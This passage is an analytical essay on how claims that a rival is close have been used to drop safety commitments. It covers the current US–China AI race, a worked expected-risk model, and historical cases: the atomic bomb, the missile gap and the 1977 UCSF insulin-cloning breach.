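# How claims that competitors are close have been used to drop safety commitments

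## Commitments, urgency claims and when the argument holds

Organisations that set out to be careful in developing a dangerous technology usually make promises about how they will do it, such as publishing their results, testing before release, capping what investors can earn, or giving the final decision to a board with no financial stake. Many have later loosened these promises, arguing that a competitor was about to develop the technology first. Governments as well as companies use this argument, and it is older than artificial intelligence (AI).

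In January 2025, on the first day of his new term, President Trump revoked an executive order by President Biden. The order had imposed basic safety reporting requirements on AI companies, as the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) describe them in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day, so the release can hardly have been the reason for the revocation. David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, said that R1 showed how competitive the race was, and that Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same" (Transformer, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*). He gave no estimate there of how much the reporting rules had delayed any company.

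A *safety commitment* is a public or written promise to limit, delay, disclose or oversee work in order to reduce harm. Biden's order committed a government to oversight, but safety commitments are more often promises that organisations make about their own conduct. A *unilateral commitment* applies regardless of what competitors do. A *competitor-contingent commitment* applies only if competitors are in a stated position or behave in a stated way, so a claim about a rival can end the obligation without anyone breaking a promise. An *urgency claim* is a statement that a rival is so close that an organisation must move faster or change its rules. *Mission drift* is an organisation's gradual or sudden departure from the purpose its founders gave it. Loosening one promise is not necessarily mission drift, which can also happen without any mention of a rival.

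### What the claims have justified

Leaders have used urgency claims to justify commercialisation, secrecy and new governance, for different reasons. Commercialisation, which means taking investors' money or selling products, is supposed to pay for faster work. Secrecy means publishing less so that the rival learns less. New governance means changing who decides, or which rules bind them, to remove a delay or a veto. If the rival turns out to be far away, an organisation can publish withheld results right away, but it can't so easily take back rights it has sold to investors or restore a board it has replaced.

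The changes can also work against each other. Arbel and Tokson point to o1, the first of OpenAI's "reasoning" models, which the company released in September 2024 while saying little about its methods. DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Arbel and Tokson argue that the secrecy did not help much, because competitors learned from the product that the approach worked at scale and then concentrated their efforts on it. The timing fits, though it does not prove that DeepSeek would have been slower without o1. Selling access to a model also lets competitors train their own models on its answers. Anthropic has documented campaigns by three Chinese companies to do this, with more than 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A company that commercialises to stay ahead may therefore lose part of its lead.

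### Five premises

Spelled out, the argument for dropping a commitment has five premises:

1. A rival is close.
2. The rival would do more harm.
3. Keeping the commitment costs the lead.
4. This particular change closes the gap, meaning the time by which one developer trails another at the same level of capability.
5. The gain exceeds the loss.

All five have to hold, and any one can fail while the other four are true. Other writers have broken the argument down in similar ways. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) identifies three assumptions in the case for giving up AI regulation for speed: that a lead lasts, that rules slow innovation, and that racing without safeguards makes a country safer. Abiri deliberately leaves aside whether a race exists.

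Speakers who call a rival close tend to run together what it can do and what it is trying to do, though a rival can be a few months behind on tests without pursuing the same goal. The evidence that China is close in ability has been fairly strong. Abiri cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese systems from nine to two percent in thirteen months. The evidence about China's intentions is weaker. Transformer notes that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national plan for AI, never mentions artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that would match people at most mental work, and that the Chinese government has made no concerted move to centralise computing power. The heads of several Chinese companies do say that they want AGI, though they spend a fraction of what Western laboratories do. As late as October 2026, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung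 judged in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

Whether the rival would do *more harm* depends on the kind of harm. Who finishes first matters a great deal if the fear is deliberate misuse, by a dictatorship for instance, but much less if the fear is that the developers lose control of the system, unless one of them knows how to keep control. Scott Alexander made this point in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*. He wrote that companies that care about alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) might have good reason to beat companies that do not, but that the matter was academic as long as nobody knew how to align AI. Katja Grace wrote in Time (2023) that the winner of this race may be the advanced AI itself.

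An organisation loses its lead by keeping the commitment only if doing so takes more time than the lead contains and nothing else can make up the difference. Four weeks of extra testing would not use up a six-month lead, and an organisation that is short of time may be able to compensate by buying more computing power. Abiri even argues that well-designed rules often speed up innovation. The support for this is indirect, because much of the research Abiri draws on concerns environmental regulation, and manufacturers adapting to pollution limits are only loosely comparable to a developer that holds back a finished model. A 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato found that the effects of environmental regulation on competitiveness were generally small.

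The premise that the particular change proposed would close the gap probably gets the least attention. When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI Action Plan in 2025, OpenAI's reply mentioned China more than 30 times, by Transformer's count, and tied it to every proposal, including faster construction of data centres, more use of AI in government and looser copyright rules for training data. Each proposal would need its own estimate of how many months it would save. Believing that the race with China is close also does not establish which policy would win it. The Biden administration and Sacks, under Trump, both held that belief, but the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips to hold China back, while Sacks argued that it was better to have Chinese AI systems running on American chips.

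The last premise is that the gain from dropping a commitment outweighs the loss. Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of Defense, asserted a version of it when he ordered the integration of AI into military systems, saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". That statement gives no figures for either risk. The size of the gain depends heavily on how long a lead lasts, so evidence that competitors are close weakens the argument. If Chinese developers can make up most of a performance gap in thirteen months, an American developer may lose whatever it gained by dropping a safeguard in about that time. Abiri makes this objection, and it is a good one. The best reply is that AI may soon speed up its own improvement, in which case a lead of a few months could grow and give its holder a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate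 everyone else. Arbel and Tokson answer that returns usually diminish, and that limits on chips and electricity would hold the leader back long enough for others to start the same process. This question is unsettled, and anyone who relies on the reply should say so, because most of the claimed gain then depends on it.

### A worked example

These figures are invented. Suppose the risk of disaster is 20% if the rival is first, 5% if "we" are first with the commitment in place, and 10% if we are first without it. Suppose also that the rival has an 80% chance of being first if we keep the commitment and 40% if we drop it.

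- Keeping it: 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 5% = 17%
- Dropping it: 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 10% = 14%

On these figures, we should drop the commitment, even though that doubles the danger of our own work. Now suppose we misjudged the rival, and its true chances are 30% if we keep the commitment and 20% if we drop it.

- Keeping it: 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 5% = 9.5%
- Dropping it: 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 10% = 12%

The same decision now raises the total risk by more than a quarter, although only the estimate of the rival's progress has changed. The table starts from the original figures and changes them so that one premise fails at a time.

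| What is different | Risk if we keep the commitment | Risk if we drop it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17% | 14% |
| The rival is not close (30% and 20%) | 9.5% | 12% |
| The rival is no more dangerous than we are without the commitment (10%) | 9% | 10% |
| Other means cut the rival's chance to 40% with the commitment in place | 11% | 14% |
| The change leaves the rival's chance at 80% | 17% | 18% |
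| Our own risk without the commitment is 18%, not 10% | 17% | 18.8% |

There is a general rule behind these numbers. Write *p* for the rival's chance of being first if we keep the commitment and *q* for its chance if we drop it. Write *R* for the risk if the rival is first, *K* for the risk if we are first with the commitment kept, and *D* for the risk if we are first with it dropped. Dropping the commitment lowers the total risk only if

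(*p* − *q*) × (*R* − *K*) > (1 − *q*) × (*D* − *K*).

The left side is the benefit of winning in cases where the rival would otherwise have won. The right side is the extra danger in every case where we finish first, including those where we would have finished first anyway. This is why dropping the promise is such a poor trade when the rival is weak. With the invented risks above, if the rival's chance of winning starts below one in three, dropping the promise can't be worth it, even if doing so removes the rival from the race altogether. We would then face a 10% risk, compared with less than 10% if we kept our promise.

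So far we have assumed that the rival doesn't react. Suppose instead that it cuts its own safeguards in response to our dropping the commitment, which raises the risk if it finishes first from 20% to 30%. If its chance of finishing first stays at 40%, the total risk is 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 10% = 18%, which is higher than the 17% we started with. But the rival presumably cut its safeguards to go faster. If that puts its chance back at 80%, the total risk is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 10% = 26%. Both developers then have the same chances of finishing first as they did originally, but with fewer safeguards. This is a *race to the bottom*, in which each competitor cuts safeguards because the others do or may.

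A rival may not respond this way if it is already going as fast as it can or has no safeguards left to cut, and then the first calculation holds. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) treats the matter as a collective action problem, in which many companies would prefer to take less risk if they could count on others to do the same. The conditions it lists as making such restraint more likely include high trust between developers and a large shared gain. A public claim of urgency probably does little to build that trust.

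### Talk of a race

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the risks of an actual race from the risks of talking as if there were one. They warned that developers might cut corners on safety and governance, and that conflict might become more likely. They thought the talk had some basis, since companies were competing for scarce researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead in AI.

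Ó hÉigeartaigh has since taken a harder line, calling the story of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" in a 2025 paper. In April 2026 Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors published a study of how technology companies have used that story in Washington. Transformer's article, by one of the four, draws on this work. According to the article, American fears of losing an AI race to China date from 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Technology companies then began to use those fears to argue against regulation. In 2018, for example, Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that warned that a Californian bill requiring safety tests would "let China take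 the lead on AI". These claims are weak evidence because the speakers stood to gain from making them, though they could still be right about China, and the article acknowledges that some of them are true believers.

Several writers argue that talk of a race helps to create one. Arbel and Tokson describe a security dilemma, in which each country's defensive investment looks like a threat to the other and prompts it to invest more. They add that a race gives laboratories either real pressure to neglect safety or "a convenient alibi" for doing so. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports a similar view from a collection of essays published at Cambridge in June 2026. Direct evidence is thin, but Transformer reports one anecdote. At a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, a Chinese participant said that the American plan, which opens by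 declaring a race for global dominance, had made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the contributors disagree about whether the greater danger lies in the race itself or in the ambiguous period before AGI arrives. Sarah Kreps argues there that accelerating development could make relations between states more stable. If she is right, speed has some value regardless of who the rival is or how it behaves, and the argument for dropping a commitment can rely less on the claim that the rival would do more harm. Rendall and colleagues, however, firmly oppose racing. They identify three dangers (being overtaken, starting a war, and losing control of the technology) and expect a race to weaken both safety practices and the rules about them.

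### Inside the organisation

Even a careful argument has to be judged by people under pressure, and research on organisations gives some reason to doubt that they will test each premise. *The governance of social enterprises* (Ebrahim, Battilana and Mair, 2014) examines hybrid organisations, which pursue a social mission by commercial means and so have to account for both social and commercial performance and answer to several groups at once. Wolf and Mair (2019) explain that some hybrids have separate activities for profit and mission, while in those they call integrated, a single activity serves both. A company that sells the technology it was set up to develop with care looks like an integrated hybrid. A faster release then brings in money and can also pass for progress on the mission, because an urgency claim implies that if the rival is worse, whatever helps the company also helps the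 world.

Departing from a mission is not always a mistake. Grimes, Williams and Zhao (2019), in *Anchors Aweigh*, note that some scholars had found that inconsistent conduct weakens supporters' commitment and damages reputation, while others had argued that organisations must act inconsistently to adapt and survive. Grimes (2019), writing for investors in *Barron's*, called it lazy to assume that mission drift does damage. Whether an organisation that drifted chose badly depends on whether its reasons were true. Boards can make the choice slower and more deliberate. Pache, Battilana and Spencer describe a protective board structure that prevents shifts in its composition and guarantees seats for each of the organisation's purposes.

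Research on threat rigidity bears more directly on urgency claims. *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (Staw, Sandelands and Dutton, 1981) proposed that a person, group or organisation whose vital interests are threatened takes in less information, attends to fewer things and moves control up the hierarchy into fewer hands. It then falls back on the response it has learned best. An urgency claim describes such a threat. If the theory is right, an organisation will be worst at checking the claim in the weeks after hearing it, because fewer people will be deciding on less information. Dropping a commitment is a change, but it can still fit the theory, because in a company of engineers the best-learned response is likely to be building faster, and the commitment is newer than that habit.

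The theory needs some caution because Staw and colleagues assembled it from earlier studies, many of them experiments on stress, and collected no new data. More than forty years later, DeBode and colleagues (2025) reviewed later research in *Old Habits Die Hard* and still asked researchers to clarify which threats produce rigidity and under what conditions. There are also known ways to reduce rigidity. *Reexamining threat rigidity* (2009) recommends borrowing from crew resource management, which trains airline crews to speak up when they think the captain has misread the situation.

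## 1939–1961: the German bomb and the missile gap

Some of the first advocates of an American atomic bomb began by trying to keep the idea secret. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist who had fled Germany, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933 and kept it secret for years. After chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938, Szilard asked physicists in the United States, Britain and France not to publish measurements that would show whether a chain reaction was possible. He was in effect asking for a commitment that each group would keep only if its competitors did, since few people would stay silent while others took the credit. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published its results in the spring of 1939, and the arrangement collapsed. American physicists revived it the following year.

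By then Szilard had decided that silence would not be enough. With help from two other émigrés, Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller, he persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt, dated 2 August 1939. The letter said that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over, and that the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, the son of a senior German official, was attached to the Berlin institute where American uranium experiments were being repeated. These facts suggested German interest in uranium but did not show how far the work had got. The letter asked only for a go-between with the government, money for experiments and a supply of ore.

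The fear of a German bomb was reasonable. German scientists had discovered fission, Germany still had Werner Heisenberg and other first-rate physicists, and the German army started a uranium project in 1939. When Roosevelt approved a full atomic programme in October 1941, nobody on the Allied side knew how the German project was going.

In June 1942 Germany in effect gave up on a bomb. The physicists told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that they would need three or four years, which was too long to affect the war, and the arms industry needed the materials and labour elsewhere. *Are you really in a race?*, Haydn Belfield's 2022 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a third reason, that Heisenberg could not rule out that fission would ignite the atmosphere. Belfield attributes the decision to Hitler, but Speer wrote in his memoirs that he dropped the project himself on the physicists'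 advice, and that small-scale work on a reactor went on. General Leslie Groves took charge of the American programme, the Manhattan Project, that September, so the American sprint got going just after Germany had dropped out.

### Alsos and Rotblat

In late 1943 Groves and army intelligence set up a mission, codenamed Alsos, to follow the Allied armies into Europe and find out how far the Germans had got towards a bomb. Boris Pash, an army officer, commanded it, and the Dutch-born physicist Samuel Goudsmit led the scientific work. The team seized papers, questioned scientists and traced stocks of uranium. It also sent bottles of Rhine water home for testing, because a reactor upstream would have left traces of radioactivity in it.

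In late November 1944, the mission found papers and letters that Weizsäcker had left in Strasbourg. Goudsmit concluded from them that Germany had no bomb and was not close to building one. British intelligence had reached much the same conclusion early that year. Some of Goudsmit's colleagues wondered whether the Germans had planted the papers, so the search continued. In April 1945 the team dismantled the last German experimental reactor, which was in a cave at Haigerloch and had never sustained a chain reaction. The Allies were thus fairly confident that there was no German bomb more than seven months before the first American test in July 1945, and nearly certain about three months before it.

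Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, was the only scientist known to have left the Manhattan Project on moral grounds. The Independent reports that he had overheard a US general remark that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Despite his doubts, Rotblat stayed because he could not rule out the Germans finding a short cut. *A man of conscience in the nuclear age* quotes him as saying that he resigned "as soon as I learned, towards the end of 1944," that the Germans had abandoned their own project (*Joseph Rotblat*).

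Security officers then produced a thick dossier accusing Rotblat of being a spy, and his belongings disappeared on the train journey home, according to a Pugwash history page, *Rotblat* (2009). He was also forbidden to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. Anyone could see that Germany was losing the war, but Rotblat had heard about the German project from a British colleague, and the ban kept him from giving this as his reason. One reader of Belfield's essay was therefore only partly right to reply that the other scientists at Los Alamos had the same information and stayed.

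Rotblat explained why other scientists stayed in a 1985 article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The most common reason was plain scientific curiosity. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. The government had spent close to two billion dollars by then and had its own reasons to finish. Szilard did not resign, but in July 1945 he organised a petition to President Truman. The 70 scientists who signed it reminded Truman that the original aim had been defence against Germany and asked him not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender. The petition did not reach him before the bombings.

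The claim about Germany had started the project, but the project no longer depended on it.

### The Gaither report and the 500 missiles

Twelve years later the rival was the Soviet Union, and the weapon was the intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. American intelligence had just overestimated the Soviet bomber force. At an air show in Moscow in July 1955, American attachés counted 28 Bison heavy bombers, and within a year the official forecast was 500 long-range bombers by about 1960. CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* attributes the count to the same ten or so aircraft flying past repeatedly. The journalist Fred Kaplan, in a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, notes that nobody has confirmed this. CIA economists discredited the forecast by reading the tail numbers in photographs of the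 bombers and working out that the factory was building them in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed.

In August 1957, the Soviet Union tested an ICBM, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. In December, American analysts forecast a first force of up to ten Soviet ICBMs between mid-1958 and mid-1959, about 100 one year later, and 500 two or at most three years after the first ten (CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program*, 1957). Their evidence was four launches from the new test range, two of which had put satellites into orbit. The Joint Staff's intelligence chief doubted that flight tests of the ICBM itself had begun.

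Kaplan argues that Air Force Intelligence got the number 500 by keeping its old bomber forecast and changing the weapon. CIA's declassified memorandum *Recent National Intelligence Estimates on Soviet ICBM Capabilities* (1959) gives some support to this. It explains that 100 and 500 were picked arbitrarily, as yardsticks for how fast the Soviet Union *could* build, because there was no evidence of what it intended. Readers outside the agencies could easily mistake such a yardstick for a prediction.

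Meanwhile a panel of outside experts, first chaired by H. Rowan Gaither, had been studying whether shelters and other defences could protect civilians in a nuclear war. More than ninety people took part, according to the US State Department's *Editorial Note*. In its report of 7 November 1957, the Security Resources Panel (1957) warned that the Soviet threat might become critical in 1959 or early 1960, when missiles could catch American bombers on the ground. It recommended increasing the planned first force of American ICBMs from 80 to 600 and that of shorter-range missiles from 60 to 240. Its most urgent measures would cost $19 billion over five years, and protecting civilians another $25 billion, when the annual defence budget was $38 billion. The panel wrote that the risk would be "unacceptable" if the country did not act at once.

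In the same report, the panel admitted that the government had "too few solid facts" about Soviet capabilities. It sensibly asked for better intelligence, even at some risk, but did not make the missile programme wait for it. The panel also said it had found no evidence to *refute* the view that Soviet intentions were expansionist, which put the burden of proof on those who doubted that view.

Some of the panel's proposals made sense whether or not the forecasts were right. Keeping bombers on alert, for instance, would protect them against a surprise attack by aircraft as well as missiles, and the panel thought they were already vulnerable to aircraft. The case for 600 missiles depended much more on the forecasts.

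The report was secret until 1973, although newspapers soon had the gist of it. The Joint Committee on Defense Production, which reprinted it in 1976, ranked it among the most influential documents in modern American strategic thinking. Eisenhower accepted only part of its programme.

### Who gained from high figures

The forecasts depended on the Soviet Union testing its missile often, and it did not. By the summer of 1958 the CIA had counted six ICBM tests. Analysts had moved the first date back by about six months that spring because there were so few tests. Later in the year they kept that date even though the tests had stopped. According to the CIA memorandum, one reason they gave was a growing suspicion that the Soviet approach to testing differed from what they had expected. They could have been right, but this reasoning meant that a lack of tests no longer counted against the forecast.

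Several groups had an interest in high estimates of Soviet missile numbers. A large Soviet force would justify a large American one, and most of the money for that would go to the Air Force. Thomas Lanphier worked for Convair, which made the Atlas ICBM. In August 1958, he and Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator preparing to run for president, met Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA. Lanphier told him that Dulles's own staff were hiding Soviet tests from him. Dulles had the claim investigated and found no evidence for it. Lanphier's sources had probably counted tests of shorter-range missiles. Lanphier objected that a missile needed at least twenty tests before anyone could rely on it, so if the Soviets had run only six, the official forecast must be wrong. He was right about that, and Dulles's staff reluctantly came to agree over the following months.

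Public estimates were higher still. In July 1958 the columnist Joseph Alsop predicted that the Soviet Union would have 1,000 ICBMs to America's 70 in 1961, and 2,000 to 130 in 1963, figures that *The Growing Missile Gap* repeats with approval. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, also benefited from the high estimates. He boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and American officials who wanted a bigger budget could quote him.

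The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, gave the lowest forecasts, and those came closest to the truth. Their rivals dismissed these forecasts as self-serving, with some justification. The Navy's intelligence chief had refused for years to believe that the Soviet Union had an atomic bomb. Each service's interest in the outcome was a good reason to check its forecast, but could not show which forecast was right.

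Secrecy made the missile gap harder to check. The RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force, stopped receiving the national estimates after 1958 and got only the Air Force's numbers. According to Kaplan, its analysts tested their conclusions against assumptions they considered cautious, such as an attack with 150 or 250 Soviet missiles, without knowing that some agencies expected 50. Eisenhower had better information. He had asked an aide what had become of the earlier bomber gap, and the answer made him sceptical of the missile gap. But much of his evidence came from the U-2, a secret spy plane, so he could not tell his critics why he was so calm.

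### What the satellites found

In an August 1960 estimate, printed in the US State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, US intelligence agencies admitted that they could not identify any operational Soviet launch site apart from the test range. They still forecast between 200 and 700 Soviet launchers by mid-1963. The Army's intelligence chief objected that much of the direct evidence was negative, and that setting it aside led to "unrealistic over-estimation". The Air Force believed that the missiles were there and the searchers had missed them. Some officers in Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, thought the missiles were in barns and monasteries.

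Analysts could rule out a missile gap only with photographs of nearly every place where Soviet missiles could be. The U-2 had not covered enough ground when Soviet forces shot one down on 1 May 1960 and ended the flights. That August, the first successful Corona satellite brought back more usable coverage of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. In the spring of 1961, Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. Analysts did not rely on his report alone. Photographs from June and July showed what real missile complexes looked like and that many suspected sites were not missile complexes.

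On 21 September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate of current Soviet strength to between 10 and 25 launchers. By then they had good coverage of more than half of the most likely deployment areas, according to the US State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The Air Force dissented and put the figure at about 50.

The table compares the forecasts with the number of launchers the Soviet Union actually had. The actual counts and the forecasts of February 1960 and June 1961 come from a CIA history that Bird and Bird reprint. The mid-1961 figures in the August 1960 rows come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

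| Forecast of Soviet ICBM launchers | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960, most agencies | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| February 1960, Air Force | 185 | 385 | 640 |
| August 1960, CIA | 150 | – | 400 |
| August 1960, Air Force | 200 | – | 700 |
| August 1960, Army and Navy | 50 | – | 200 |
| June 1961, main estimate | 50–100 | 100–200 | 150–300 |
| June 1961, Air Force | at least 120 | 300 | 550 |
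| June 1961, Army and Navy | "a few" | 50–100 | 100–200 |
| September 1961, most agencies | 10–25 (September) | – | 75–125 |
| September 1961, Air Force | about 50 | about 100 | about 250 |
| **Actual launchers** | **4** | **38** | **91** |

The main US intelligence forecast of Soviet intercontinental missiles for mid-1961, made less than eighteen months earlier, was 35 to 50 times too high. Even the Army and Navy's forecast in August 1960 was twelve times too high. Once the agencies had photographs, they correctly forecast the number nearly two years ahead.

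They had also misread the early tests. The first Soviet ICBM worked, but it was huge, could not stay fuelled for long, and needed elaborate launch facilities. Soviet leaders built only four launchers for it, as the US State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963) confirms, and waited for a better missile. The United States had about forty ICBMs in 1961, so the missile gap was in America's favour.

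The American build-up continued anyway and reached more than 1,000 ICBMs by 1967.

### Were these mistaken races?

Belfield presents both cases as a warning to people who work on AI. In each, well-meaning experts believed they were racing a totalitarian enemy and pressed for a national sprint, although Germany decided not to race in 1942 and the Soviet Union decided the same in 1958. Belfield argues that the main effect was to make dangerous weapons arrive sooner, perhaps by a decade for the bomb and five years for the missiles. Belfield expects that AI researchers may one day face the same temptation, most likely over a feared Chinese project, and advises them to check that they really are in a race, to be wary of secrecy and not to give up their influence as experts too easily.

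The account is broadly accurate, but some details are doubtful. Belfield dates the discovery that there were only four Soviet ICBMs to June 1961, following the memoir of Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on the missile gap at RAND. But the June estimate was still 50 to 100, and in September the agencies' lowest figure was ten. The estimates of lost time are guesses. Eisenhower had given ICBMs top priority in 1955, two years before the Gaither report, so the missile gap can't explain the whole American programme.

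One reader replied that this account relied on some hindsight. The reader argued that people who don't know what an enemy is doing have to weigh the possible outcomes, and that a Nazi monopoly on nuclear weapons was among the worst imaginable. Belfield largely agreed, calling the decisions of 1939–42 and 1957–59 defensible.

The inequality in the previous section helps show when this defence holds. In 1941 the rival's chance of being first, *p*, was unknown but not small, and the harm if it won, *R*, was enormous, so a sprint could justify a great deal of added danger. By the end of 1944 *p* was close to zero, so sprinting gave almost no further protection against a German bomb. People could still defend the project by citing Japan or the Soviet Union, but those arguments needed their own evidence. Similarly, it was reasonable to fear hundreds of missiles just after Sputnik, but much less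 reasonable in August 1960, after nearly three years of searching had not found a single operational base.

Another reader objected that two chosen cases cannot show that people generally overestimate their rivals. Belfield conceded this too, and said the essay was meant as a cautionary tale. Other cases of overestimation include the bomber gap and the Soviet biological weapons programme of the 1970s, which grew partly from a false belief that the United States was cheating on the treaty banning such weapons. But American officials underestimated how quickly the Soviet Union could build an atomic bomb, expecting it to take about a decade when it took four years.

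In September 1961, while US intelligence agencies were cutting their estimate of Soviet ICBMs, they forecast 350 to 450 launchers for the medium- and intermediate-range missiles that threatened Europe. By October 1963 they had identified about 675 launch positions. They had overestimated the Soviet force that could reach America but underestimated the one that threatened Europe. This looks more like a mistake about what Soviet planners wanted than a general habit of exaggeration.

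Some races were real. After the first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, the US Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, recommended against developing the hydrogen bomb. Truman overruled them in January 1950. Soviet physicists had been working on a hydrogen bomb design since 1948. The United States tested its first full hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a partly thermonuclear bomb nine months later and a full one in 1955. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bombs, later wrote that Soviet leaders would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness.

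The claim that a rival was close was true this time, but the case made by Oppenheimer's committee did not depend on it being false. Most members argued that an American hydrogen bomb would not deter the Soviet Union from building one, and that if the Soviet Union ever used one, the United States could reply just as effectively with the atomic bombs it already had.

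## 1976–2003: insulin cloning and the human genome

Biologists have also raced against rivals who really were close. In the 1970s, a university group broke a safety rule while competing to isolate the insulin gene. In the 1990s, the publicly funded Human Genome Project temporarily lowered its completeness standards to keep up with a company, but it kept releasing its data free every day.

### Asilomar and the NIH rules

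In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA spliced together from different organisms. The committee feared that altered bacteria might carry harmful genes out of the laboratory. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, in California, to decide how to proceed. All but four or five voted to let most of the work resume under safeguards, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991). Donald Fredrickson became director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in 1975. NIH adopted the Asilomar statement almost at once as interim rules for the laboratories it funded, and issued full guidelines on 23 June 1976. These set out which laboratories, bacteria and plasmids (small rings of DNA that can carry foreign genes into bacteria) scientists could use for each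 kind of experiment. Scientists could not use a new plasmid until NIH had certified it.

Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?* notes that there are no known violations of the voluntary pause. The first known breach of the guidelines occurred about seven months after NIH issued them.

### An uncertified plasmid

At the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), the laboratories of William Rutter and Howard Goodman were trying to clone the rat insulin gene, which meant getting bacteria to copy it. Their main academic rival was Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard. When someone asked Rutter whether Gilbert's entry would be a problem, he replied, "There's nothing better than a good battle" (Bourne (2011), in *Paths to Innovation*). Gilbert's group then lost months because the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had banned recombinant DNA experiments. The council lifted the ban in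 early 1977.

The UCSF team wanted to use a new plasmid called pBR322, which was easier to work with than the older ones. In mid-January 1977 an NIH committee approved it provisionally but asked for more data before the director certified it. Axel Ullrich, a young German researcher in Goodman's laboratory, heard the news through a chain of phone calls. He took "approved" to mean that he could begin, so he started using the plasmid.

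On 4 February he and others in the laboratory learned that NIH had not certified the plasmid. They made no new clones but kept growing and examining the ones they had, and by 2 March they knew they had the insulin gene, the first mammalian gene anyone had cloned. The university's biosafety committee later found "no satisfactory explanation" for the work they did after 4 February.

Nobody seems to have argued that Harvard was so close that the rule had to be set aside. Cook-Deegan attributes the original breach to confusion, but adds that the competition was intense. Laboratories close to a result worked around the clock, while the NIH committee met four times a year. The race could therefore create pressure to set the rule aside without anyone making a claim of urgency that an outsider might have checked.

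The work could also make money. On 9 March Goodman told the drug company Eli Lilly that he had a rat clone. Within days he was also negotiating with Genentech, a start-up co-founded by his UCSF colleague Herbert Boyer, whose laboratory had made the plasmid. Goodman's notes of a call to Genentech on 15 March read: "Lay low. Not approved. Can't apply for patent yet."

### What happened to the clones

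In mid-March Rutter telephoned NIH's deputy director for science, DeWitt Stetten. They agreed that the team would destroy the clones and that Rutter would not formally report the breach. On 19 March Ullrich poured hydrochloric acid on the bacteria. NIH certified a different plasmid, pMB9, on 18 April, and three weeks later the researchers submitted a paper saying they had cloned the gene with pMB9. Rutter and Goodman announced the result at a press conference on 23 May. Neither the paper nor the press conference mentioned pBR322.

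The journalist Nicholas Wade first reported the story in *Science* on 30 September. *DNA Violations* (1977), in The Harvard Crimson, reported that other scientists began to ask how UCSF had finished so fast under the rules when Harvard was taking considerably longer. Some of Rutter's colleagues doubted that anyone could have repeated the experiment in three weeks. Rutter and Ullrich insisted that they had, and Bourne, a former UCSF department chair, writes that the charges "were never substantiated".

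That is hard to reconcile with a 1995 court decision, which Cook-Deegan reprints. The university had sued Eli Lilly over insulin patents, and the judge found clear and convincing evidence that the published sequences came from the pBR322 work. The judge also found that the team had kept purified DNA from the destroyed clones, as Rutter and Goodman had admitted in letters to each other that March. Lilly's main expert witness, Gilbert, had lost the race to UCSF, but his evidence came from UCSF's own records. They showed that DNA fragments from the pBR322 experiments started and stopped at the same points as the published ones. Ullrich himself agreed that one of the matches was highly unlikely to be chance.

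The judge ruled that the university could not enforce the patents. On appeal, the Federal Circuit reversed that part of the decision in *Regents of the University of California v. Eli Lilly and Co* (1997), because neither the breach nor the misnamed plasmid would have mattered to a patent examiner. The court did not dispute the judge's factual finding, and wrote that pBR322 "appears to have been used".

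### The Senate and the rule-makers

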